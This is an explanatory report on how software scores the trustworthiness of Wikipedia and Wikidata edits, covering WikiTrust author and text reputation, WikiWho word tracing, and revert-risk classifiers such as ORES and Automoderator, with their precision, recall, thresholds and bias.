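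Adler and colleagues reported better results for later versions of the system, which they tested on six language editions of Wikipedia, mostly with data up to late 2009. Precision ranged from 43% on the Polish edition to 58% on the Dutch and English editions, and recall from 77% on English to 96% on Dutch. These figures cover all revisions, so they are more comparable to the 2007 results for all authors than to those for registered authors. The definition of low reputation is also uncertain, because the 2010 preprint of *Reputation Systems For Open Collaboration* sets it at the lowest 10% of reputation values and the published version sets it at the bottom 20%.

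### Acceptance and truth

Even a perfect prediction of whether an edit will survive would not show whether it is true. Adler's dissertation, *WikiTrust*, states that its measures capture "group consensus" about a piece of text and do not measure its truth. West (2010), in *Calculating and Presenting Trust in Collaborative Content*, goes further and proposes defining trustworthy content as whatever meets the expectations of the community that hosts it. That definition is sensible for people who run a wiki, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose wants to know whether the answer is right.

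Inaccurate text can survive even when everyone edits in good faith. In a student project, Stöger followed troop numbers and casualty figures for historical battles across several language editions of Wikipedia. In most cases the numbers rarely changed, and the differences between languages persisted or even grew. If two editions give different death tolls for the same battle and nobody edits either one, both figures survive, though they can't both be right. The contributors who added them would still gain reputation as other people edited the rest of each article.

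That happens because the rules treat every later edit as a review of the whole page. An editor who fixes a comma in the last paragraph is counted as approving the casualty figure in the first, probably without having read it. Mistakes in specialised facts are the most likely to survive, since few of an article's editors could recognise them. Zhemao, a hoaxer whose fake articles stood for years, could have built up an excellent reputation in the same way.

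An edit's survival also depends on whose words it removes. *A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) studied about 1.4 million revisions by registered editors of English Wikipedia and found that editors were more likely to revert a change if it removed words written by people who were still active and so likely to notice. This held regardless of the quality and experience of the person making the change. Wikipedia's policies discourage editors from treating an article as their own, but the pattern suggests that some do. A correction to a neglected article may therefore be more likely to survive than an equally good correction to an article with a possessive author.

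Halfaker and colleagues found that contributors had their work rejected more often as they gained experience. This seems to conflict with the Tor study, in which accounts with more than one edit had far fewer reverts than first-time editors. Both could be true if contributors improve mostly during their first few edits and then take on more contested subjects. Either way, a revert can reflect the article someone chose to work on as well as the quality of what they wrote.

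### Other ways to count survival

The 2007 rules count survival in revisions. The Signpost's *Vandalism study* (2007) describes a University of Minnesota team that instead weighted surviving words by page views, which gives more credit for text that many people see. Survival can also be measured in days or seconds.

Halfaker and colleagues prefer to measure survival in revisions rather than time, because bad text can last for months on a page that people seldom edit, and because editors examine a page more critically than readers do. Their measure, which is simpler than Adler and de Alfaro's, counts the later revisions that each added word survives, then averages the logarithm of that count over all the words. An editor's score is the average of this measure over their recent work.

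Counting revisions can also delay scoring. If nobody edits an article for two years, none of its sentences, true or false, gather any votes in that time. West lists this delay among the main drawbacks of the approach and expects it to be worse on small wikis, where fewer people check edits. A company's internal wiki might never produce enough revisions to score anybody.

Researchers used these measures for years before anyone checked them thoroughly against human judgement. In *Measuring the Quality of Edits to Wikipedia*, Biancani (2014) points out that the evidence for Halfaker and colleagues' measure was indirect, because it showed that articles that improved were more likely to have had editors with high scores. Biancani asked online workers whether individual edits had made an article better or worse. Their answers tended to agree with the survival scores, but the pilot had only 63 ratings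 of ten edits, far too few to be conclusive.

### Adding the article to the author

Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, using the full histories of the French and Turkish Wikipedias up to autumn 2017. The French one alone had more than 65 million edits. They scored each edit with much the same longevity formula, averaged over up to ten later revisions, and called an edit bad if more of it had been undone than kept. They then trained a model on the first 90% of edits and used it to predict which of the remaining 10% were bad.

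One of the models knew only who had made the edit. It is a stand-in for author reputation in general and does not use the 2007 rules. The team's own model also took account of the article. In its basic form, every user has a skill and every article a difficulty, and the probability that an edit survives is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(skill − difficulty + b)])

The constant b reflects how often edits survive overall. If a contributor's skill plus b is 3, their edit has an 88% chance of surviving in an article of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance in an article of difficulty 4. A fuller version also learns which kinds of article each person edits successfully.

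Yardım and colleagues compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect model would score 1.

| Information used | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every edit) | 0.131 | 0.168 |
| Author only | 0.313 | 0.410 |
| Author and article, basic model | 0.399 | 0.494 |
| Author and article, full model | 0.413 | 0.503 |
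| More than 80 features of the author, article and edit | 0.453 | 0.552 |

Knowing only the author helped a lot, but the results were still well short of what was possible. Adding the article closed more than half of the gap to the classifier in the last row, which was built by the Wikimedia Foundation and also examines the edit itself. An author reputation that ignores the article is unfairly low for people who work on difficult subjects. On French Wikipedia, ten articles identified by earlier research as the most controversial, including those on Jesus and the September 11 attacks, all ranked among the hardest 3% to edit.

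The full model also showed that skill doesn't carry over well between subjects. On both wikis, the clearest division was between popular culture and topics such as scientists and historical figures, and people who edited one successfully were often less successful with the other. A single reputation for each author hides this difference. Scoring authors separately by subject would give a retrieval system more relevant scores, but each would be based on fewer edits.

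About 20% of the edits in the test came from users the software had no record of. For these edits it could only use an average, while the classifier with 80 features could still use what the person had written.

### What became of the method

Adler, de Alfaro and their colleagues turned the system into WikiTrust, a Firefox extension that coloured the words of a Wikipedia article by how trustworthy it calculated them to be. The software also calculated authors' reputations but did not display them, because the team did not want to change how contributors treated one another.

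Survival measures have lasted longer as research tools. The software library *mw.lib.persistence* calculates how long words persist on a page. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) describes TokTrack, a dataset that lists the revisions in which people added, deleted or restored every word ever written in the English Wikipedia articles that existed in October 2016, about 13.5 billion words in all. *Towards Content-driven Reputation for Collaborative Code Repositories*, by West and Lee, applies the approach to shared software code. *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia* (Zhang, 2025) examines 140,593 revisions to explain why some sentences persist, considering the timing and surroundings of an edit as well as who made it.

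None of these gives a retrieval system an up-to-date score for someone who has just edited a page. Wikimedia's *Host API for token persistence dataset* records a request for a service that would have let other software look up how long words had survived. Wikimedia declined the request, although the data size estimated in it was about 0.7 terabytes, which is not much for a large company. A developer who wants current author reputations will probably have to process the edit histories and update the scores as new revisions arrive.

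## How is trust assigned to a passage written by many people?

A 200-word wiki passage may contain the work of a dozen people. To score it, software has to find the revision that introduced each word, give the word a trust value based on who wrote it and who left it in place, and combine those values. WikiTrust did this for English Wikipedia, and the words it rated as low-trust were about 17 times as likely as the average word to be deleted in the next revision. But averaging the values can hide a newly planted sentence, and the method assumes that editors approve of any text they leave unchanged, though they may never have read it.

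### Tracing each word to its author

Software that traces words by comparing each revision only with the one before it, and credits new words to the person who saved them, credits the wrong person when somebody restores deleted text. Suppose a vandal blanks the bridge article in revision 105 and Devi restores it in revision 106. Every word in 106 is missing from 105, so the software credits Devi with the sentence Marta wrote in 2016.

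The software therefore has to store a lot of deleted text. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced 13.5 billion words and symbols, of which only 7.7 billion were still in English Wikipedia's articles at the end of October 2016.

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013), in *Attributing Authorship of Revisioned Content*, traced the words in 75 articles with more than 200 revisions each, once by checking only the previous revision and once by checking all earlier ones. The two methods gave different results for more than three-quarters of the words, mainly because of vandalism and its repair.

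One partial remedy is to restore the original credits when a revision is identical to an earlier one, but this fails if Devi corrects a spelling mistake while restoring the page. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky instead search the page's history for matching runs of words and give each word the earliest origin that any match supports. The runs are usually at least four words long, since shorter ones would produce false matches when different people independently write phrases like "such that". If somebody changes Marta's sentence to "The bridge opened in 1932", the first four words still match revision 101 and remain Marta's, and the new editor gets credit only for "1932".

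The record of past text takes up about ten times as much space as the current page, or three times when compressed. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky reduced it to 55% of its size by deleting text that had been absent from the page for more than 100 revisions and 90 days, which changed only 2.1% of the credits. They did not trace text between articles, because a record covering all of English Wikipedia would have needed about a terabyte. So if an editor moves an old section into a new article, the software treats the section as that editor's new work.

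### WikiWho

*Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text* (Flöck, 2016) describes WikiWho, a later tool that traces words faster. WikiWho splits each revision into paragraphs and looks for an identical paragraph anywhere in the page's history. Where it finds one, the words keep their old origins. It splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences and does the same. Only sentences that still have no match go through a slower word-by-word comparison with the previous revision.

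Flöck and colleagues report that WikiWho traces 95% of words correctly, more than de Alfaro and Shavlovsky's method. They put WikiTrust's accuracy at about 50%, based on a small earlier test. Flöck helped build WikiWho and run both tests, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even at 95% accuracy, a 200-word passage would have about ten wrongly traced words on average, as many as a short planted sentence might contain.

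Developers can look up the origin of each word in an article through WikiWho, a free public service that moved to Wikimedia's own servers in February 2022, according to the GitHub documentation for a tool that uses it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add all remaining languages to WikiWho* says that the service covers English and about a dozen other languages. Chinese is harder to add because the software needs adjusting for Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, according to Phabricator's *Add zhwiki to WikiWho*.

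For other wikis, a developer would have to run the software themselves. Processing English Wikipedia took Flöck and colleagues about 25 days on one large server. Rust Digger, a directory of software written in the Rust programming language, lists a rewrite that processes about 1.3 million pages of German Wiktionary in two minutes. The original processed about 300 pages in one to two minutes, though it is unclear from the listing whether those pages were of similar length.

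### How WikiTrust gives each word a value

Text trust is a score for words or passages, computed from who wrote them and who left them in place. WikiWho shows where a word came from but doesn't score how far to trust it. *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) describes WikiTrust's version, which gives every word a value from 0 to 9 using Adler and de Alfaro's author reputations, converted to the same scale.

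New words start at 0.4 times their author's reputation. Each time somebody edits the page, the software then raises every word whose trust is below that editor's reputation:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (editor's reputation − old trust)

The method applies the formula a second time to words in the paragraphs that the editor changed. The author's own edit counts too, so new text from an author with a reputation of 9, the maximum, gets a trust of about 5.5. Text from an author with a reputation of 0 stays at 0 until another editor revises the page. If editors with a reputation of 9 then change other parts of the page, the text's trust rises to 1.8 after the first edit, 3.2 after the second and 4.4 after the third.

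Editors can't raise a word's trust above their own reputation, so accounts with a reputation of 2 can't raise it above 2, however many edits they make. In a version designed to resist manipulation, the software also records the last three people who raised each word's trust and ignores further increases from them, so one person can't make a sentence look well reviewed by saving the page repeatedly.

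Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning without adding any text. If an editor removes "not" from "The bridge is not open to lorries", trusted authors still wrote all the remaining words. WikiTrust therefore lowers the trust of the words on either side of the cut, here "is" and "open", to the value that new text from that editor would get. It does the same at the edges of moved passages.

Deleted words keep a trust value in case someone restores them. A deletion by an editor with the top reputation halves a word's trust, while a deletion by an editor with a reputation of 0 has no effect. A vandal therefore can't erase the trust of a page's text by blanking the page.

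### How well low trust predicted deletion

Adler and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen English Wikipedia articles with at least 200 revisions each. They checked whether a word's trust, computed only from the page's history up to that point, predicted its deletion in the next revision. They gave little or no weight to deletions that other editors soon reversed, since many of these were vandalism.

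Words in the bottom half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted. They had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for text in general. In the bottom fifth of the scale, the chance was 62%. Words with the highest trust lasted about 4.5 times as long as words with zero trust.

These are good results for a method that doesn't analyse what the text means. But a filter that removed everything in the bottom half would have discarded two words that survived the next revision for every one that didn't. The results also come from heavily edited articles and may not apply to rarely edited ones, where a word gets few chances to gain trust or be deleted.

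### Would the age of the text do as well?

A simpler rule would trust text more the longer it has lasted. Adler and colleagues tested this by treating every editor as if they had the top reputation and starting all new text at 0, so that a word's trust depended on how many revisions it had survived. They compared the two methods using words with a trust of 4 or less:

| Measure | With author reputation | Age in revisions only |
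|---|---|---|
| Low-trust text deleted in the next revision | 33% | 17.5% |
| Deleted text that had low trust | 66% | 72.5% |
| Trust level exceeded by 90% of all text | 7.6 | 5.4 |

Age predicted slightly more of the deletions, but a much larger share of the text it marked as doubtful survived. Much of that text was recent work by editors whose contributions usually last. Age would also be easier to manipulate, because anyone could make text look older by saving the page repeatedly. The test could not measure this, since its data came from before editors knew about the system. Using age also saves little work, because the software still has to trace every word.

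Measuring a sentence's age in days has a different problem, because it ignores how often people edit the page. If the rule requires only a few days, false text on a neglected page soon qualifies, but if it requires months, good text about current events hardly ever does. Flöck and colleagues use a cutoff of 48 hours in their analysis because a word is very unlikely to be deleted after that. On a neglected page, the word may have survived only because nobody has looked at it.

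### Why the average hides a planted sentence

A retrieval system that ranks passages needs to turn all these word values into a score for each one. Suppose a 200-word passage about the bridge contains 190 old words with a trust of 8 and a new ten-word sentence from Visitor88, with a trust of 0, advertising the Corran ferry. Leaving out the small drop in the words next to the insertion, it compares with two untouched passages like this:

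| 200-word passage | Average trust | Lowest trust |
|---|---|---|
| All words at 8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 190 words at 8, ferry sentence at 0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| All words at 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

The passage with the advertisement has a higher average trust score than the untouched passage in the last row. The minimum reveals the advertisement regardless of the text's length, but the average hides it more as the text gets longer. In a 5,000-word article, the same sentence would lower the average only from 8 to 7.98.

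Harmless changes can also lower the minimum. If a newcomer corrects one misspelled word, the lowest trust in the passage falls to 0, just as it does for the advertisement. An error in tracing a single word can have the same effect.

Averaging the word scores in each sentence and taking the lowest average would reduce these false alarms. The ferry sentence would still score 0, while a 20-word sentence with one corrected word would score 7.6. But a one-word edit can also change a date or a dose. In an example from Adler and colleagues, somebody changed the Danish prime minister's surname from "Fogh" to "Fjogh", a pun on the Danish word for a fool. A sentence average would probably have hidden that edit. The word-level minimum is therefore safer for deciding which passages to check, as long as the system doesn't reject everything it flags.

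Software can also keep a count of the words at each trust level instead of combining the counts into one number. *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, by De Alfaro, Pye and Adler, uses these counts in a classifier for new edits. The classifier first tests the change in the number of words at the lowest level since the previous revision. In the ferry passage, ten new words at 0 would stand out.

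### Silence as approval

None of these ways of combining the values helps if a false sentence has already gained high trust. If nine editors with the top reputation each change something elsewhere in a long article, the formula above raises the trust of a newcomer's false sentence from 0 to 7.8, even if none of them has read it. The sentence would then look like ordinary settled text, since 90% of the text in the test articles had a trust above 7.6.

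Because editors don't read everything, Adler and colleagues apply the formula twice to the paragraphs an editor has changed. To their surprise, this made no appreciable difference to the results. They suggest that people usually edit the parts of an article that others have just edited, leaving little low-trust text elsewhere to be affected.

That finding doesn't show that unread text is safe. Every edit still raised the trust of the whole page, and the test measured only deletions. If nobody reads a false sentence, nobody deletes it, and its high trust counts as a correct prediction. Adler and colleagues chose not to compare trust values with the truth, which they considered poorly defined and very laborious to assess. In 2010, they called their use of the word "trust" a mistake and preferred "text reputation", because users expected more of "trust" than a number computed from edits.

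A stricter system could count people as reviewers of a sentence only if they had edited its paragraph. The nine editors would then leave the false sentence's trust score at 0, but accurate sentences in paragraphs that nobody needed to change would also keep their starting scores for years.

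## How well can software predict that a new edit will be reverted?

Software can use the edit itself and public data about the account to estimate how likely a new edit is to be reverted, even if the text hasn't yet survived any later edits and its author has no record. This estimate, called the revert-risk score, is useful for choosing which edits to check first, but at settings that catch most bad edits, most of the flagged edits are never reverted. On German Wikipedia, one such setting caught about 80% of the edits that people later reverted, but only 18% of the edits it flagged were later reverted. The score also can't show whether a claim is true, and false text that reads like ordinary editing is the hardest to catch.

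### From word lists to language models

Early classifiers looked for clumsy vandalism. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that used features such as the share of capital letters and the frequency of certain words.

ClueBot NG reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia without waiting for a person, so its operators set it to avoid mistakes and accept that it will miss a lot of vandalism. It learns from edits that volunteers help to review. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when false positives (good edits it wrongly treats as vandalism) are limited to 0.1%. With an older limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. If 50 of every 1,000 edits were vandalism, the stricter setting would revert about 20 of them, along with one good edit.

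In 2016 the Wikimedia Foundation developed ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service), which scores edits and leaves the decision to people. It uses more than 80 features and did best in Yardım and colleagues' comparison. Wikipedia's list of recent changes can mark high-scoring edits with a coloured circle so that patrollers look at them first. ORES combines data about the edit and the editor with lists of rude and informal words. People have to compile those lists for each language, which is one reason ORES covered only 28 languages when Trokhymovych and colleagues tested it.

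The foundation's newer revert-risk models learn from past reverts, so volunteers don't have to label examples. The language-agnostic model is fast and works on every language edition, according to MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*. The multilingual model also analyses the words. It is slower and was trained on 47 languages.

### How the multilingual model scores an edit

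The model scores an edit in four steps:

1. Software compares the new revision with the previous one and lists the sentences that the edit inserted, removed or changed. It also counts changes to other elements, such as punctuation, references, tables and images.
2. Three copies of a small language model score the text, one for each kind of change. Each copy estimates the probability of a revert. A fourth copy sees only the page's title and estimates how often people revert edits to that page.
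3. If the edit contains several changes of one kind, the software takes both their average score and their highest.
4. A final classifier, built from many decision trees, combines these scores with the size of the edit, the language and data about the user, such as whether they have an account and which user rights they hold. It produces one number between 0 and 1.

In one of the paper's examples, somebody without an account added a remark about the reader's "ugly face" to the article on balaclavas and gave "grammar" as the reason for the edit. The score for the inserted text was one of the main reasons the model rated the edit as risky.

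Only about 56% of the edits in the test changed sentences. The rest changed things like images or references, and for those the model can use only the title and the other data. Scoring took a median of one second per edit on ordinary processors.

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained the model on 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022, with at most 300,000 from each language. The only label was whether somebody had reverted the edit, which can be misleading during an edit war. Suppose Visitor88 adds the ferry advertisement to the bridge article, Devi removes it, Visitor88 puts it back and Devi removes it again. Visitor88 reverted Devi's first removal, so that good edit has the same label as vandalism. The team therefore discarded every revert that the next revision undid.

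They also left out edits by bots and edits that created new pages, so the model isn't designed to score the first version of an article. That is a serious gap for a retrieval system, because hoaxes like Zhemao's are fake from the first version.

### How it compares with ORES

The team tested the model on about 1.1 million edits from the week after the training period, and compared it with ORES in the languages that ORES supports. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reverted edit higher than a randomly chosen unreverted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yardım and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve instead, so their numbers aren't comparable with these.

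The last column below gives precision, the share of flagged edits that people reverted, when the threshold is set to catch 75% of all reverted edits.

| Model | AUC, all edits | AUC, unregistered editors only | Precision at 75% recall, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every unregistered editor | 0.75 | 0.50 | 7% |
| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Multilingual, without text scores or user data | 0.82 | 0.75 | 18% |
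| Multilingual, with text scores | 0.84 | 0.78 | 20% |
| Multilingual, with user data | 0.87 | 0.76 | 27% |
| Multilingual, with both | 0.88 | 0.79 | 28% |

The full model is modestly better than ORES across all edits. To find 75 reverted edits, patrollers would have to check about 268 flagged edits instead of 341. The gain is larger for unregistered editors. None of them has an account, so the model has to distinguish their edits by what each person did.

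As the first row shows, flagging every edit made without an account, regardless of its content, is enough to reach an AUC of 0.75. Whether the editor had an account was also the most influential of the full model's 137 features.

### Bias against unregistered editors

People reverted unregistered editors' work about eight times as often as registered editors' work in the test data. To measure bias, Trokhymovych and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the edits that each model flagged:

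| Source of the decision | How many times as often it affects unregistered editors |
|---|---|
| Actual reverts | 7.9 |
| ORES | 20.0 |
| Multilingual, with text scores and user data | 9.5 |
| Multilingual, with text scores only | 3.1 |

By this measure, ORES greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups, and the full multilingual model exaggerated it slightly. The team treats the ratio in actual reverts as the ideal, which makes sense if those reverts were fair. But prejudice may have caused some of them, as it may have in the Tor study, and a model trained to match them will reproduce that prejudice.

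Removing the user data takes away most of this bias but moderately reduces precision. At 75% recall, precision falls from 28% to 20%, so finding 75 reverted edits means checking 375 flagged ones instead of 268. Scores without user data also suit a retrieval system that already considers account standing, because it would otherwise count the same evidence twice. However, the team chose the version with user data as its best model, so a developer who wants the version without it would have to train it from the published code.

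Temporary accounts have not changed much about revert prediction. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator*, the models treat editors with temporary accounts the same way as unregistered editors.

### What a 15% false-positive rate means

Scores become flags when they cross a threshold, and Foundation staff chose thresholds in 2025 for the filters that highlight edits for patrollers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis* describes the method, which uses the language-agnostic model. For each wiki, the software finds the threshold that would have flagged 15% of the past edits that nobody reverted. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for many more wikis, apparently from the same model, using edits from August 2024 to September 2025. Both analyses leave out edits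 that were themselves reverts.

The results for each wiki come as a confusion matrix, a table that sorts edits by what the model predicted and what happened. For German Wikipedia, with a threshold of 0.56, it looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 108,265 | 26,904 | 135,169 |
| Not reverted | 486,875 | 2,759,048 | 3,245,923 |

Three rates follow from it:

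false-positive rate = 486,875 / 3,245,923 = 15.0%

recall = 108,265 / 135,169 = 80.1%

precision = 108,265 / (108,265 + 486,875) = 18.2%

Precision is so much lower than recall because good edits greatly outnumber bad ones. Of every 1,000 German edits, people reverted 40, and the model flagged 32 of those. It also flagged 144 of the 960 edits that nobody reverted, so only 32 of the 176 edits it flagged had been reverted.

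The flag is still informative, since people reverted about 18% of flagged edits and only 1% of the others. A retrieval system can also act on weaker evidence than a bot can, because using the previous revision of a page doesn't delete anyone's work. But a system that held back every flagged edit on German Wikipedia would hold back about 18% of all edits there, most of them harmless.

The same false-positive rate gives very different results elsewhere:

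| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of edits reverted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |

On Japanese Wikipedia, the model flagged 30,792 of 55,274 reverted edits, or 56%. On Malay Wikipedia, it flagged 2,693 of 8,896, or 30%, only twice the rate at which it flagged edits that nobody reverted.

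One likely reason is how common unregistered editing is. In the data that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected in 2022, people without accounts made 46% of the edits on Malay Wikipedia and 4% of those on Urdu Wikipedia. Both ORES and the multilingual model tended to do worse in languages with more unregistered editing. Where nearly half of all edits are unregistered, the lack of an account is weak evidence about any one edit. This explanation is tentative because the threshold tables come from a different model.

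Recall is the same on Urdu Wikipedia as on German Wikipedia, but precision is only 1% because people reverted about one Urdu edit in 530. The table can't show whether Urdu Wikipedia gets very few bad edits or has too few patrollers to find them. If patrollers are missing many bad edits, some of the 125,039 "false positives" were real problems.

Precision is higher where reverts are common. In the earlier analysis, editors had reverted 11% of all edits on Turkish Wikipedia and 42% of the flagged ones.

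The thresholds range from 0.26 to 0.94, so a retrieval system that covers several languages can't use one cutoff for all of them.

### A score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A revert-risk score is meant to estimate a probability, but its value can't be read as a percentage. Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *Revert prediction data request*, a member of the foundation's staff, asked colleagues how many edits a bot would revert at various thresholds. They supplied these figures for English Wikipedia in January 2022, again using the language-agnostic model:

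| Minimum score | Edits flagged | Share of flagged edits that people reverted | Share of all reverted edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 234,217 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 89,821 | 57% | 18% |
| 0.98 | 17,967 | 75% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 3,655 | 89% | 1.1% |

People had reverted fewer than half of the edits that scored 0.90 or more. On Spanish Wikipedia the share was 60%.

The multilingual model's scores are probably too high because of how it was trained. Reverted edits are rare, so Trokhymovych and colleagues gave each one extra weight in training. This helps the classifier recognise them, but also trains it as if they were more common than they are.

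Foundation staff use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. In the discussion of the English figures, it means the share of flagged edits that had not been reverted, which is 25% at a threshold of 0.98. In the tables for patrollers' filters, it means the share of unreverted edits that the model flags. By that definition, the rate at 0.98 is 4,476 out of 2,148,599, or 0.2%.

### Automoderator's stricter threshold

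The foundation's Automoderator tool automatically reverts edits with very high scores. Administrators on each wiki decide whether to use it and choose the threshold. The original specification, on Wikimedia Phabricator, treats any value below 0.95 as 0.95, so that nobody can accidentally set the threshold far too low. Chris Albon, who worked on machine learning at the foundation, recalls a threshold of about 0.985 on Turkish Wikipedia. He says the tool is meant to save volunteers from dealing with obvious vandalism such as swear words.

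Based on the English figures, a threshold of 0.98 would catch fewer than 5% of the edits that people revert. So Automoderator leaving an edit in place is almost no evidence that the edit is good. Even so, Ukrainian Wikipedia switched the tool off after reviewing its mistakes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*.

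The foundation has since added the multilingual model as an option. Wikis can set its threshold between 0.85 and 1, and the foundation advises starting near 0.99. Only Bengali Wikipedia had switched to it by spring 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *set AutoModeratorMultiLingualRevertRisk with available wikis*, and a software fault was then preventing it from working. Scores from the two models aren't interchangeable. Staff estimated that 0.975 on the language-agnostic model corresponds to about 0.87 on the multilingual one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *enable admins to enable and configure the multilingual revert risk model*.

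It is unclear how often Automoderator would be wrong with the new model. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* gives estimated error rates of 1% at a threshold of 0.87 and 10% at 0.65, based on Indonesian Wikipedia. Staff then tried the 0.87 threshold on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 83 edits a day, or roughly 580 of the 4,508 in the sample, while people and bots together had reverted 509. A staff member concluded that the estimated error rate was probably wrong for that wiki.

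Manual checks also point to more mistakes. For Wikimedia Phabricator's *Repeat Automoderator testing process with Multilingual Revert Risk data*, a staff member looked through about 200 edits to English Wikipedia with scores between 0.9 and 1, counting doubtful cases as mistakes by the model. A colleague did the same for German:

| Score | English: correctly flagged | German: correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
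| 0.90 | 38% | not checked |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 81% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 96% |

The person who did the English check called it unscientific, and it can't have covered many edits at each score. Its results are still hard to reconcile with a 1% error rate at 0.87, unless the 1% is a share of all good edits rather than of the bot's reverts.

Another way to estimate a bot's error rate is to count how often somebody other than the original editor undoes its reverts. This happened to 6.2% of reverts by the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7% of those by the bot on Romanian Wikipedia, which uses the multilingual model at a threshold of 0.95. Before seeing the Romanian figure, a volunteer familiar with that bot had said its error rate was much higher than 1%. The count includes only mistakes that a third person noticed and corrected. If a bot reverts a newcomer's good edit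 on a page few people watch and the newcomer gives up, the revert counts as correct.

### A model for Wikidata

Wikidata is Wikimedia's database of facts, which search engines and voice assistants use to answer questions. In 2017 somebody vandalised its entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito" as the answer. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a classifier for such edits.

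A database entry has no prose style for software to judge, so the team's method, Graph2Text, turns each changed fact into a short text containing the subject, the property and the value, in this case Bulgaria, its anthem and the song. One language model scores these texts and changes to names and descriptions, and a final classifier combines the scores with data about the edit and the editor. To find 99% of the vandalism in the test data, patrollers would have to check 29% of edits using this method, compared with 55% using ORES.

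A version that ignored the editor did about as well as one that used only data about the editor and the circumstances of the edit. Earlier Wikidata models couldn't perform that well without information about the editor. The version that ignored the editor also treated newcomers and unregistered people more equally than ORES did.

The team also tested the classifier against human judgement. An experienced editor labelled 1,000 edits as ones to keep or revert, and the team removed those the editor was unsure about, leaving 755. Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.932 on these labels, about the same as the 0.924 it had when predicting actual reverts, so it seems to have learned something about quality as well as about patrollers' habits. But this result applies to edits that an expert can judge with confidence, and the excluded edits may well include subtle false claims.

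Trokhymovych and colleagues cleaned the Wikidata labels more thoroughly than the Wikipedia labels, removing edits that people had reverted themselves and edits from edit wars. These two filters removed 57.7% of the edits originally labelled as reverted, so more than half of the reverts in the raw data were poor evidence that anything was wrong with the edit.

### Why "likely to be reverted" does not mean "false"

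Good edits are often reverted too, as the volunteers' ratings of Italian edits showed. The English Wikipedia figures count any edit that somebody undid by restoring an earlier version of the page, whatever the reason. For a study of vandalism, foundation analysts proposed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* to count an edit only if the editor was unregistered or had fewer than 25 edits, and somebody else reverted the edit within 24 hours. That should leave out many ordinary disputes, but it also leaves out hoaxes that last longer than a day and anything an experienced editor plants.

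A page's subject also affects the score. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied edits to the pages of US politicians during the 2024 presidential election. Revert risk rose around major political events and was higher on Republicans' pages than on Democrats', especially on Donald Trump's. These differences could reflect more bad edits, more arguments or both. In the multilingual model, a page's title alone can raise the score, so an accurate correction to a contested page may get a higher score than a false statement on a page where reverts are rare.

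Errors that nobody notices distort the models in the opposite direction. The training data labels an unnoticed false claim as an edit that wasn't reverted, so the classifier learns to treat similar edits as acceptable. The test data labels these claims the same way, as it did for WikiTrust, so a model could do well in every test above and still miss most of the errors that people miss.

The models can also influence the data used to train later models. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* compares edits that score just above and just below the point at which Wikipedia's interface highlights them. Edits on either side are about equally likely to be damaging, but moderators' behaviour changes abruptly at that point. Some reverts therefore happen partly because an earlier model flagged the edit, and a new model trained on them will partly learn to predict what the earlier model flagged.

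### Why fluent planted text is the hard case

Visitor88 might add an insult in capital letters to the bridge article, or might add "The bridge closed to traffic in October 2026" with a reference to a local newspaper that never reported a closure. The language models' training data includes many reverted edits with insults, but the false sentence about the closure resembles thousands of legitimate updates. The software would have to rely mainly on information about the account to flag that sentence, and this wouldn't help if an established editor had added it.

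The multilingual model can count the references an edit adds, but its inputs don't include the contents of the cited sources. Human checkers have found false text by looking up the references. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how the editor Ilyas Lebleu checked a sample of articles that people had translated with AI. One article cited a book page for information about the La Bourdonnaye family, but the page didn't mention the family. In other articles, the translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

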